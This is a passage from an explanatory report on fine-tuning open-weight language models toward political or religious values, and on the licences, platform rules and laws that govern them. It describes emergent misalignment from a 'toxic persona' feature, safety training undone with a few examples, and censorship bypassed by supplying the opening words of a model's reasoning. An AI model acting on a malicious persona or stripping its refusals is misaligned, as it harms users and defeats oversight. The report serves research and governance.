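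The strongest evidence that the spread reflects a coherent outlook comes from diluting the training data. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* found that adding an equal amount of neutral data made the economics models as consistent as the original. Yet the left-leaning model trained on such a mixture kept half of its political shift, so that part of the spread doesn't seem to depend on the model contradicting itself. However, the researchers ran only a few trials, and their 175 questions were mostly about safety, personal advice and the model itself, not politics.

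An identity can also be coherent without being consistently left-wing or right-wing. One version of GPT-4.1, trained on snobbish praise of classical music, moved right on personal relationships and slightly left on the environment. A haughty music professor could plausibly hold that mixture of views, even though it looks random on a political scale. Identity and noise can also occur together. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training can both move a model towards a darker character and weaken its ability to keep any character consistent.

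### Changing only one thing

A small-business association that wants a model to give market-friendly advice and otherwise stay the same may be better off prompting the model than training it. In the right-leaning economics experiment, five examples in a prompt produced about 80% of the intended change on economics and much less change on other topics, even though the prompt told the model to apply the same outlook to every topic. A prompt restricted to economics might affect the model's answers on other topics even less.

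If the association does train a model, gentler settings probably won't solve the problem. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open-weight models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and measured how often the behaviour appeared on others. The two rates followed approximately

Φ⁻¹(p_other) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where p_trained and p_other are the rates on the trained subject and on another one. The function Φ⁻¹ stretches rates near 0% and 100% so that the relationship becomes a straight line with slope β. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the LoRA rank mostly moved models along the same line. These settings reduced the spread mainly by weakening the behaviour on the trained subject as well.

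Restricting training to a model's last three layers helped with unsafe answers. For models trained on medical questions and tested on home repairs, the slope was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers. It made no difference for flattery, which was about as common on new subjects as on the trained one. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test political or religious values, so the association would have to find out whether its own outlook behaves more like unsafe answers or flattery. Nadaf (2026) took a more drastic approach in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Removing the internal structure behind the spread stopped broad misalignment, but also removed the behaviour that the training had taught.

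Reading the training data isn't a dependable check either. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026) showed machine-learning researchers 64 datasets and asked them to predict a side effect of each. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time, so the association could cheaply use one to check for side effects. Many of these datasets came from a search for surprising side effects, so ordinary data may be easier to judge.

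The association would still need to test the finished model on subjects far from business, including health, and compare it with a copy trained on balanced business advice. Testers should ask each question several times, because an average can hide contradictory answers. Even these tests would detect only the changes the association thought to look for.

A developer could also use the training data to show the model which subjects the new outlook shouldn't affect. The neutral examples in the economics experiment were about programming and everyday tasks, so they didn't train the model to keep its old views on crime or the environment. Adding questions on those subjects, with the original model's own answers, would address the problem more directly, though Graham and colleagues didn't try it. A church could do the same, but it would have to decide which of its beliefs belong together. It may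 want training on its teaching about marriage to change the model's answers on divorce but not on immigration, and the model can't infer that boundary from examples about marriage alone.

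## Why a little training can change expressed values

Fine-tuning on two hundred answers about economics shifted GPT-4.1's views on crime, and fine-tuning on thirty answers about Taiwan led a small Qwen model to repeat the Chinese government's position. Pretraining uses terabytes of text, so it is surprising that so few examples have this effect. The most likely explanation is that they teach the model little that is new. A pretrained model has already processed writing by socialists, libertarians, popes and atheists, and can continue a text by any of them. Fine-tuning may only have to make one of those ways of writing the default.

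### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a general version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. "Alignment" here means turning a raw model into an assistant. The hypothesis doesn't mention moral or political values.

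To test it, they fine-tuned a pretrained LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 examples, without preference training. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time and at least as good as that of Google's Bard 58% of the time.

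Thirteen of the training examples were full or partial refusals of harmful requests. The tuned model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent. A few examples therefore taught it to refuse, but not reliably.

Human comparisons may have favoured the superficial alignment hypothesis, because people notice an answer's tone more easily than its mistakes. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used benchmarks with objective answers. On mathematics and multi-step questions, a handful of examples taught models the right style, but their scores kept rising with more examples. Models could also learn new facts after pretraining and use them. The researchers call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

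*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) suggests that how much of alignment a model can acquire through a simple change to its final layer, which turns internal activity into word probabilities, depends on the task. Such a change was enough for safety and for reducing toxicity, but not for school mathematics or TruthfulQA. If opinions resemble refusals more than arithmetic, builders should be able to change them with little training and without much effect on ability, as many have.

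The early value changes that Bhatia and colleagues measured also fit the hypothesis. The researchers suggest that models trained on WildChat became more neutral because its conversations were with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. The models apparently copied this way of answering, and their measured values changed with it.

### How much information does a new outlook need?

Part of the dispute arose because nobody had defined "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with a measurement:

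C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given a model with weights θ

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a LoRA file, and the researchers count its length in bits. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics. Without such a program, the pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 151 kilobytes took Olmo to 78.4%, and much larger ones added little. The smaller SmolLM3, however, reached its best score only with a program of about six gigabytes. Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right, since a tiny amount of information can produce most of an improvement, but the rest may require far more.

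Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't measure values, but their approach helps explain several earlier results. The instruction "Answer as a conservative Republican would" takes up only about 40 bytes, yet role-play prompts like this shifted models' politics in Korver and colleagues' audit, which means the models already contained detailed information about partisan opinion. In Paschalides and colleagues' study, fine-tuning separated distant positions further than prompting did. The extra distance may come from additional information in the examples, or training may just make a model apply the information it already has more strongly.

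Facts are different because a short instruction can't supply a catechism's paragraph numbers to a model that hasn't learned them. This could explain why the small Catholic model sounded scholastic but invented its citations, and why OpenScriptura warned that its fine-tuning affected form, not facts.

### A political direction shared across topics

The hypothesis doesn't explain why training on one political subject changes answers on others. To explain this, researchers have looked at activations, the numbers a model computes in each layer as it processes text.

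Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, asked three open-weight chat models to write statements by each of 552 American politicians. They recorded the activations x of each attention head, a component that moves information between words. For each head they then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts a politician's position from those activations:

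ŷ = θ · x

The prediction ŷ runs from liberal to conservative, and the researchers compared it with a standard score based on votes in Congress. The probe's weights θ define a direction in the model's activation space. In Llama 2 7B, the best head's predictions correlated at 0.854 with the real scores of politicians left out of the probe's training. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation was only about 0.15.

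The same probes, with no further training, also predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. The models therefore seem to represent something more general than congressional voting records or memorised facts about famous politicians.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain political information, but not that the model uses it when it writes. To test that, Kim and colleagues changed the activations during writing:

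x′ = x + ασθ

σ is the usual spread of the head's activations, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. Positive values of α made essays more conservative, and negative values more liberal. The correlation between α and the essays' slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and just under 0.4 for the other two models. The push affected essays on all nine subjects tested, most reliably those on immigration and abortion. If fine-tuning on taxes moves a model along a shared direction like this, its answers on immigration should shift too.

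Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a similar direction in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of tweets, one Republican and one Democratic, about 94% of the time. When Tam amplified the direction, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with either praise for equal coverage or "a nightmare for taxpayers", depending on the sign.

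Tam calls the changes systematic, but two of the five published examples don't fit well. The model still opposed repealing Obamacare when Tam pushed it right, and it criticised adding judges to the Supreme Court when Tam pushed it left. Tam also couldn't trace statements that the model attributed to real politicians. Removing the direction didn't make the model neutral, since it then called Medicare for All a step back for patients. Tam suggests some of the political lean may lie in other directions or reappear in later layers.

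Zhang and colleagues looked for individual units, called neurons, instead of directions. For each of six topics, they trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of a model and found the neurons whose activations differed most between the two. About 5% of all neurons met their cut-off for each topic. About 4.35% of all neurons met it for every topic, so roughly 87% of the neurons selected for each topic were shared by all six.

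To test whether these neurons affect opinions, they copied the neurons' activations from a right-leaning model into the original model while it wrote. Copying the shared neurons' activations moved its answers to the right on all topics, while copying those of topic-specific neurons mainly affected that topic. Freezing the shared neurons during training reduced the spread, but freezing randomly chosen ones didn't have the same effect. The benefit varied by subject. In Llama 3.1 8B, freezing the shared neurons lowered the measure of spread from 0.847 to 0.433 after training on crime, but only from 0.547 to 0.505 after training on science.

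All this work uses American politics, where opinions on many subjects line up with party. Kim and colleagues warn that one liberal-conservative line may describe less polarised countries poorly. Hu, Yang and colleagues caution in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can mix up separate political concepts. A builder who adjusts a model along one "conservative" direction may be changing its economic views, religious views and style of speech together.

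### Features for a whole character

A character can link behaviours that share no political theme. Wang and colleagues studied this in GPT-4o after training it on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each of the model's activations into a few "features" from a large set, here 2.1 million. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

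Wang and colleagues found the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the bad training. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that had the greatest effect on malicious behaviour. The most important was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. Several of the other features represented sarcasm.

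According to the researchers, training a model on bad car advice strengthens a reckless or malicious character, because such a character is likely to give that advice and so helps the model reproduce the training answers. The same character would also give bad advice about money and medicine. The model's loss of its tendency to refuse requests can't be the main cause, because the researchers saw similar results in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

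Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of experiment on four open-weight models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced malicious answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. As a control, they strengthened 50 random features in each of three other models. The random features produced malicious answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by meaning.

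However, only a fifth of the chosen features worked, and those that changed most during training weren't the most effective. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the important features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make models malicious, but training on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. This may be because the answers show the assistant itself talking like a villain, rather than a character in a story.

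Agiza and colleagues found that training on plain text changed models' politics much less than training on instructions with answers. This difference matters to movements with large archives. The persona explanation remains unproven for political training. Graham and colleagues think it accounts for part of the spread from economics to other subjects, but they did not test the cause.

### Why old behaviour can return

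New training can change what a model usually writes without removing its ability to write something else. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found this pattern in refusals. Its authors compared models before and after safety training at each position k in an answer, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(k) = average of Σ p(v) log [ p(v) / p₀(v) ]

The sum covers every possible next token v. The trained model gives v the probability p(v) and the original gives it p₀(v), so D(k) is zero where the two models agree completely. Most of the difference was in the first few tokens. Making an untrained model more likely to begin with a refusal phrase made it about as safe as the trained one.

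*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that training changes little after the opening of a refusal because a pretrained model can already finish a sentence that begins "I can't help with". The remaining words are already probable, so they provide only a weak learning signal. DeepSeek R1's censorship also seems to have depended on the opening words, since Naseh and colleagues got the model to answer nearly all their censored questions by supplying the first words of its reasoning.

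Value tuning may go deeper than this, because an essay in favour of lower taxes has to keep taking the same side, while a refusal has a standard opening. Someone could test this by giving a tuned model the first sentence of an opposing essay and seeing whether it continues the argument or returns to its trained position. The depth of the change also depends on the training method. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, changed their predictions throughout answers to safety questions but had little effect on answers to general questions.

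The total change to the model can also be small. A LoRA file is large compared with its training examples, but most of its size isn't new information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare a mathematics dataset of about 30 million bits with a model of about 3 billion parameters. Storing even one bit of change per parameter would take 100 times as much space as the data. A small change can still have broad effects if it acts on a shared direction, but it may be easy to disturb. For example, storing Perplexity's smaller R1 1776 at lower precision brought back some refusals.

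An experiment by Wang and colleagues is further evidence that training can hide a behaviour without erasing it. They retrained one copy of their insecure-code model on secure code and another on good health advice. Both nearly stopped giving malicious answers, but the copy trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code. A builder who repairs a model with unrelated examples should therefore retest the behaviour that caused the problem.

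The original chat model, like the fine-tuned one, got its usual manner from a relatively small amount of training after pretraining. The same underlying model can answer with either set of values, and training makes one more likely. The change therefore doesn't show that the original values are the model's real ones and that the new values only hide them.

### What this says about the orthogonality thesis

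The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing effective ways to reach a goal. If the thesis is true, people can't assume that an AI system will adopt humane goals just because it is very capable.

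Perplexity and Huawei moved R1 in opposite political directions, and each reported little loss of ability. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions of GPT-4.1 were about equally good at arithmetic. These cases are good evidence against the idea that a model with a certain level of ability must express a particular set of opinions.

But the experiments changed the opinions models express, while the thesis is about final goals. A model that writes a good case for lower taxes may not pursue lower taxes. Two models with opposite politics could have the same goal, such as giving the kind of answer their training rewarded, or no stable goal. The experiments also cover a limited range of ability, and the thesis matters most for systems far more capable than people.

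Right-wing tuning damaged one Mistral model's logic, and economics training changed views on crime, but neither result refutes Bostrom's thesis. The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which are easy to produce by fine-tuning a model that learned from human writing. It also doesn't imply that a model's values are independent of one another, so it is consistent with the finding that changing one value can change several others.

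The distinction between opinions and goals arguably matters less once a model works as an agent. An agent acts by writing text, such as a command to send an email or reject a job application, and other software carries it out. If tuning changes which applicants the model recommends, it affects applicants whether or not the model has a final goal.

This is a good reason to take expressed values seriously, but stated opinions may not predict actions. In Paschalides and colleagues' study, for example, the progressive Llama made unexpectedly moderate choices on bills. To learn about goals, researchers would need to give long tasks to agents tuned towards opposing views and block the easiest route to the outcome each one favours. If an agent repeatedly found other routes to that outcome, even when nobody asked for its opinion, that would be much better evidence of a goal than an essay it wrote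 about taxes.

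## What licences, platforms and laws can limit

OpenScriptura downloaded a model from Alibaba, spent at most about $16 on training each version and published the result. Alibaba could have set conditions in its licence, the website could have refused to host the weights, and a government could have regulated the training or the use. All three controls exist, but they mostly target harmful uses and include few rules about a model's politics or religion.

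### What the licences forbid

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses.

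Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids using the model to break the law, promote terrorism or exploit children, among other things. The policy has no rule against giving a model a political or religious outlook. The licence also requires the name of any published model built from Llama to begin with "Llama", as the Llama 3.2 licence did.

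The naming rule would help users of value-tuned models see whose model they are starting from, but developers don't always follow it. DeepSeek distilled DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B from Llama 3.3, whose licence has the same rule. According to Chae and colleagues, DeepSeek's distilled models are subject to their base models' terms as well as to the MIT licence, so the name should have started with "Llama".

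Google's policy for Gemma bans dangerous, illegal and deceptive uses, and it also covers modified versions, including Qatar's Fanar-27B. It does not stop a state from fine-tuning Gemma to its national values. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen too, but Chae and colleagues left it out of their count because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. OpenScriptura could therefore have complied fully with Qwen3-8B's Apache licence without learning that the policy existed.

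DeepSeek restricted how people could use DeepSeek-V3 but released R1 under an ordinary MIT licence, as *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) notes. Perplexity could therefore reverse R1's politics, and Huawei could reinforce them, without DeepSeek's permission. Microsoft releases its Phi models under open-source licences with guidance to obey the law and take care in high-risk uses. Such guidance clearly has limits, since Brighteon's first model, a version of Phi-2, made false claims about vaccines.

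### Can developers enforce their terms?

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, reported that no developer had yet sought damages or a court order against someone who broke its terms, although some had suspended accounts. They cited Stable Diffusion, an open image model, as an obvious test case, because its licences ban uses such as making sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people have used it to do so. When San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites offering such images, the case relied on California law, not on a model's licence.

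Developers may be reluctant partly because licences usually depend on copyright. The owner of a work allows others to copy it on certain conditions, and anyone who ignores them infringes the copyright. But copyright protects human authorship, and a model's weights are produced by an automatic training process. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, the conditions lose their main legal support.

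A developer could still sue for breach of contract. Henderson and Lemley warn that some US courts won't enforce a contract against copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets the weights from another user may never have seen the terms. Chae and colleagues say US courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. They also argue that the Apache licence grants such broad rights that it leaves no room for a separate use policy, which makes Alibaba's policy for Qwen look especially weak.

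Restrictions also disappear as people pass models on. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences through 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a project adopted a model, the project's permissive licence dropped restrictions that had applied to the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that restrictive Llama and Gemma licences also tended to give way to permissive ones in fine-tuned versions. A church that downloads a model several steps removed from Llama may not know that Meta's terms ever applied.

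Unenforced terms can still affect behaviour. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) predicts that businesses will comply because breaking the terms carries a legal risk. That seems right for a company with lawyers and customers, such as Gloo, but an anonymous hobbyist has much less to lose.

### Hugging Face's rules

A platform can act faster than a court. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* says that when users flag a model as high-risk, the company considers showing it less prominently, asking its maker to screen who gets access or make it private, or disabling access. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, Hugging Face bans illegal content and all sexual material involving minors. People must take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before they upload anything that could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terrorist material. The company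 can remove content and close accounts.

None of this rules out a partisan or religious model, and R1 1776 has been on Hugging Face since its release. But the site has sometimes acted against political content. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that it took down several models that imitated the Chinese president singing but left up similar models of Joe Biden. A co-founder said that making models for "political purposes" violated the terms of some underlying software, and that impersonation without consent violated Hugging Face's own rules.

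The ban on impersonation has little to do with a model's outlook, and Hugging Face could apply it to Xi and Biden alike. The rule about political purposes is a bigger problem for the models in this area, because enforcing it consistently would exclude RightWingGPT's open-weight successors and perhaps R1 1776. The platform looks partisan if it applies the rule to one politician and not another.

Hugging Face also struggles to enforce its clearest rules. OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the research group AI Forensics found that seven of nine image-editing tools on the site produced fake nudes without anyone trying to bypass their safeguards. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, which the content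 policy forbids. If Hugging Face misses models with explicit file names, it is unlikely to notice when a theological chatbot stops refusing dangerous requests.

A model removed from one site can reappear on another. After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people. Its users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that copies went to Hugging Face.

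### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act requires "providers" of general-purpose models to document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to areas such as public health and security.

The Act doesn't say when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, it uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A modifier becomes a provider if

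compute for the modification > ⅓ × compute for the original model

OpenScriptura's model shows how high this threshold is. Suppose the project had spent its whole $16 on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI training, at $2 an hour. That pays for 8 hours, or 28,800 seconds. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training, so the total is

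28,800 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ operations

The true figure would be lower, because training never runs at a processor's full theoretical speed.

For the original model, a standard estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Qwen3-8B has about 8.2 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens:

6 × (8.2 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

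A third of that is about 6 × 10²³ operations, some 20,000 times the most OpenScriptura could have used. At the same price and the same unrealistic efficiency, reaching the threshold would cost over $300,000. If modifiers can't find or estimate the original figure, the Commission's fallback threshold for a model without systemic risk is a third of 10²³ operations, still more than 1,000 times OpenScriptura's maximum.

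Larger projects also stay below the threshold. Compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training text, so someone who retrains a whole model crosses the threshold only after using about a third as much text as its developer did. For Fanar, Qatar's institute continued pretraining Gemma 3 27B on about 120 billion tokens, under 1% of the roughly 14 trillion Google had used.

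The European Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no change to this threshold in its description of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026.

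Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's values have changed. In the Taiwan and country-music experiments, a hundred examples or fewer were enough to shift a model's politics. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, notes that the Commission will assess case by case whether a change is significant, so compute need not decide the outcome. But even a political change that takes a lot of compute may not count as significant, because the Commission's test is about generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

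Lowering the threshold would not achieve much either. A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. If the modified model is open source and poses no systemic risk, most documentation duties disappear, leaving the copyright policy and the summary of training data. The summary could usefully show, for instance, which books and articles Brighteon had selected, but Brighteon wouldn't have to test whether its model's medical claims were true.

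Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers and order them to withdraw models. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Other parts of the AI Act depend on how people use a system, so they apply however little the tuning cost. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless it's obvious. This would matter for a service built on AtakanTekparmak's models, which describe themselves as human believers. From December 2027, stricter rules will cover systems that screen job applicants. A company that tuned a model to favour one political side and used it to rank applicants would have to comply even if the training had cost $16.

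### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, it sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order covers only government purchases, so it doesn't stop anyone from publishing a libertarian or Calvinist model.

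*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how to apply the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their internal rules, and Government Executive (2025) reports that they must also review existing contracts and change those that don't comply. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observes that, despite the order's charged language, the guidance resembles the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts.

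Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Perplexity's own test of R1 1776 shows why self-evaluation is a problem, since it checked whether the model answered but not whether its answers were true.

The word "intentionally" leaves another gap, because ordinary fine-tuning can shift a model's politics by accident. A vendor could truthfully say it had not intentionally encoded partisan judgements and still sell a model that leans heavily to one side. Closing the gap would require an agreed test of neutrality, which researchers don't yet have.

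### Shariah certification

Malaysia wants to certify that a model has particular values. In September 2025 the religious affairs division of the prime minister's department signed a letter of intent with Zetrix AI, the maker of NurAI, to develop a Shariah compliance framework for AI. JAKIM, the department responsible for Islamic affairs, already recognises foreign bodies that certify halal goods in nearly 50 countries, according to PR Newswire. Zetrix AI says JAKIM would guide NurAI's certification, governance and ethical standards.

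A letter of intent is only an agreement to work together. The plan also has an obvious conflict of interest, because Zetrix would help design the standard that its own product has to meet. JAKIM could reduce the problem by inviting other developers and scholars to help write the tests, and by keeping the questions secret from all the companies it certifies.

Food certification is also an imperfect model for certifying chatbots. An inspector can check a factory's ingredients and methods, and the next packet should be much like the last, but a chatbot's answer can change with the wording of a question, the system prompt or the documents it retrieves. A useful certificate would therefore have to identify an exact version of the whole service and lapse when the developer changed it. It should also name the school of religious law it covers.

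Users and companies could presumably ignore a Malaysian certificate, but a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must follow China's rule on core socialist values.

### China's draft export controls

Many builders in this area depend on Chinese base models, so China could limit value tuning abroad by restricting their supply. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

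The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. R1 and Qwen3-8B are already public, so the draft should not affect OpenScriptura's and Perplexity's existing models. It would also ban some exports outright. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), these include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. Developers would be unlikely to release such models publicly anyway.

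Access to future models is less certain. Even a simplified licence is a restriction, and Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had talked with companies including Alibaba about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If China kept its best models at home, builders elsewhere would have to use older Chinese models or switch to other countries' open weights. They could still tune the models they already had to any values they liked.

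### A shared safety floor

One response is to separate safety from other values. Every model would refuse a short list of requests, such as help with building a chemical weapon or making sexual images of children, and each community would choose its model's other values. Chae and colleagues propose part of such a system, with standard use policies and licences written for open-weight models. Their policies would be rules for people, whereas the full system would also include refusals trained into the model.

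The best argument for a shared floor of refusals is that communities with little else in common would want much the same one. Catholics and Bitcoin advocates would both object to a chatbot that helped someone poison a reservoir. If they agreed to refuse such requests, they could differ on everything else without each having to start a debate about safety. A shared floor would also save work, because a small church could add a ready-made set of refusals to its training data and run an existing test.

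There is fairly encouraging technical evidence that a model's views can be changed without making it less safe. Microsoft removed R1's political censorship and halved its rate of harmful answers in the same project. A model trained on Zhang's invented religion could also learn to refuse harmful requests. But Qi and colleagues found that mixing refusals into ordinary training data restored only part of the safety lost in fine-tuning, so a builder would still have to test whether the finished model is safe.

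Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence can count as open source even if it restricts uses that seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly single anyone out. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, does not accept restrictions on fields of use. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned systems that create sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and developers must take reasonable measures to prevent their systems from doing so. The ban doesn't cover text-only models.

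The main objection is that someone has to decide what the floor covers, and that choice expresses values. Chinese officials might want it to cover separatism, and American publishers might want copyright included. Brighteon's readers would probably see a rule against false claims about vaccines as the censorship they were trying to escape. If a few large companies set the floor, they would impose their own politics on everyone who built on it.

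This is a good argument for a short list, but not for having no list. The list could cover only requests where a useful answer would help someone seriously harm other people, and leave out opinions. It would include helping to make a nerve agent but not arguing for Taiwanese or Uyghur independence. That is still a moral position, since it puts physical safety above an unlimited right to information, but people with very different beliefs can accept it.

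A short list wouldn't cover a model that tells parents vaccines don't work, even though a child could die as a result, or one that encourages a user with diabetes to stop taking insulin. Adding medical falsehoods to the list would prevent some of these deaths, but would require an authority to decide which medical claims are false. For models that people run themselves, communities with opposing views of medicine may accept nothing stricter than published test results on health questions. A company that sells health advice could face stricter rules.

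In practice, nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, copies were already in circulation. The Commission can withdraw a model from the European market, which could close download pages and commercial services but wouldn't delete copies on people's laptops. Henderson and Lemley note that developers have no reliable way to prevent harmful changes to openly released weights, and Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's safety training with a handful of examples.

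A floor in an open-weight model would therefore depend largely on cooperation. This seems realistic for builders such as OpenScriptura and Rhema, which have no apparent wish to help anyone make weapons. They need a cheap way to check whether tuning has damaged the model's original refusals. If someone wants to remove the refusals, the remaining controls are outside the model. Companies that host models can test them and shut them off, and the police can pursue people who use them to commit crimes. If knowledge is dangerous enough, the developer of the base model has to act before release, by keeping that knowledge out of the training data or by not publishing the weights.

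### What a model card should report

A model card is the page that describes a published model. Chae and colleagues found a card for 99.6% of the models in their sample and counted safety-specific fields in 75.2%. The second figure is a poor measure of quality. On safety, many cards contain only a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of a test or a failure. The most popular models were no better documented than the rest. Cards also rarely name the other models that produced the training data. Chae and colleagues want cards to cover a model's origins, the source of its safety behaviour and the results of realistic safety tests.

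A card for a value-tuned model should go further and report:

- The exact base model, whether it had already had chat and safety training, and any licence terms that still apply. People disagree about the base of both NurAI and Satoshi 7B.
- The values the builder intended, who chose them, and which subjects the training was supposed to leave alone.
- Who or what wrote the training answers. ChristianGPT's came from GPT-3.5, which a church might want to know before it relied on them.
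- Scores for the base model, the tuned model and a copy tuned on neutral text, each with and without the recommended system prompt. Without them, users can't tell what the tuning achieved or what caused any damage.
- Results in every language the model is meant for, because a loss of ability may appear in only one of them, as it did with R1 1776.
- Answers to harmful requests, counted separately for each kind of harm and for plain and disguised requests. A model that has learned to protect song lyrics shouldn't get credit for refusing to help with cybercrime.
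- Changes on subjects outside the training data, including health, with each question asked several times.
- The numerical precision of the version tested, because quantization can bring back old refusals.
- The name of any judge model, its full instructions and which end of the scale is which, so that nobody has to guess whether a Reformed model encourages people to become Catholics.

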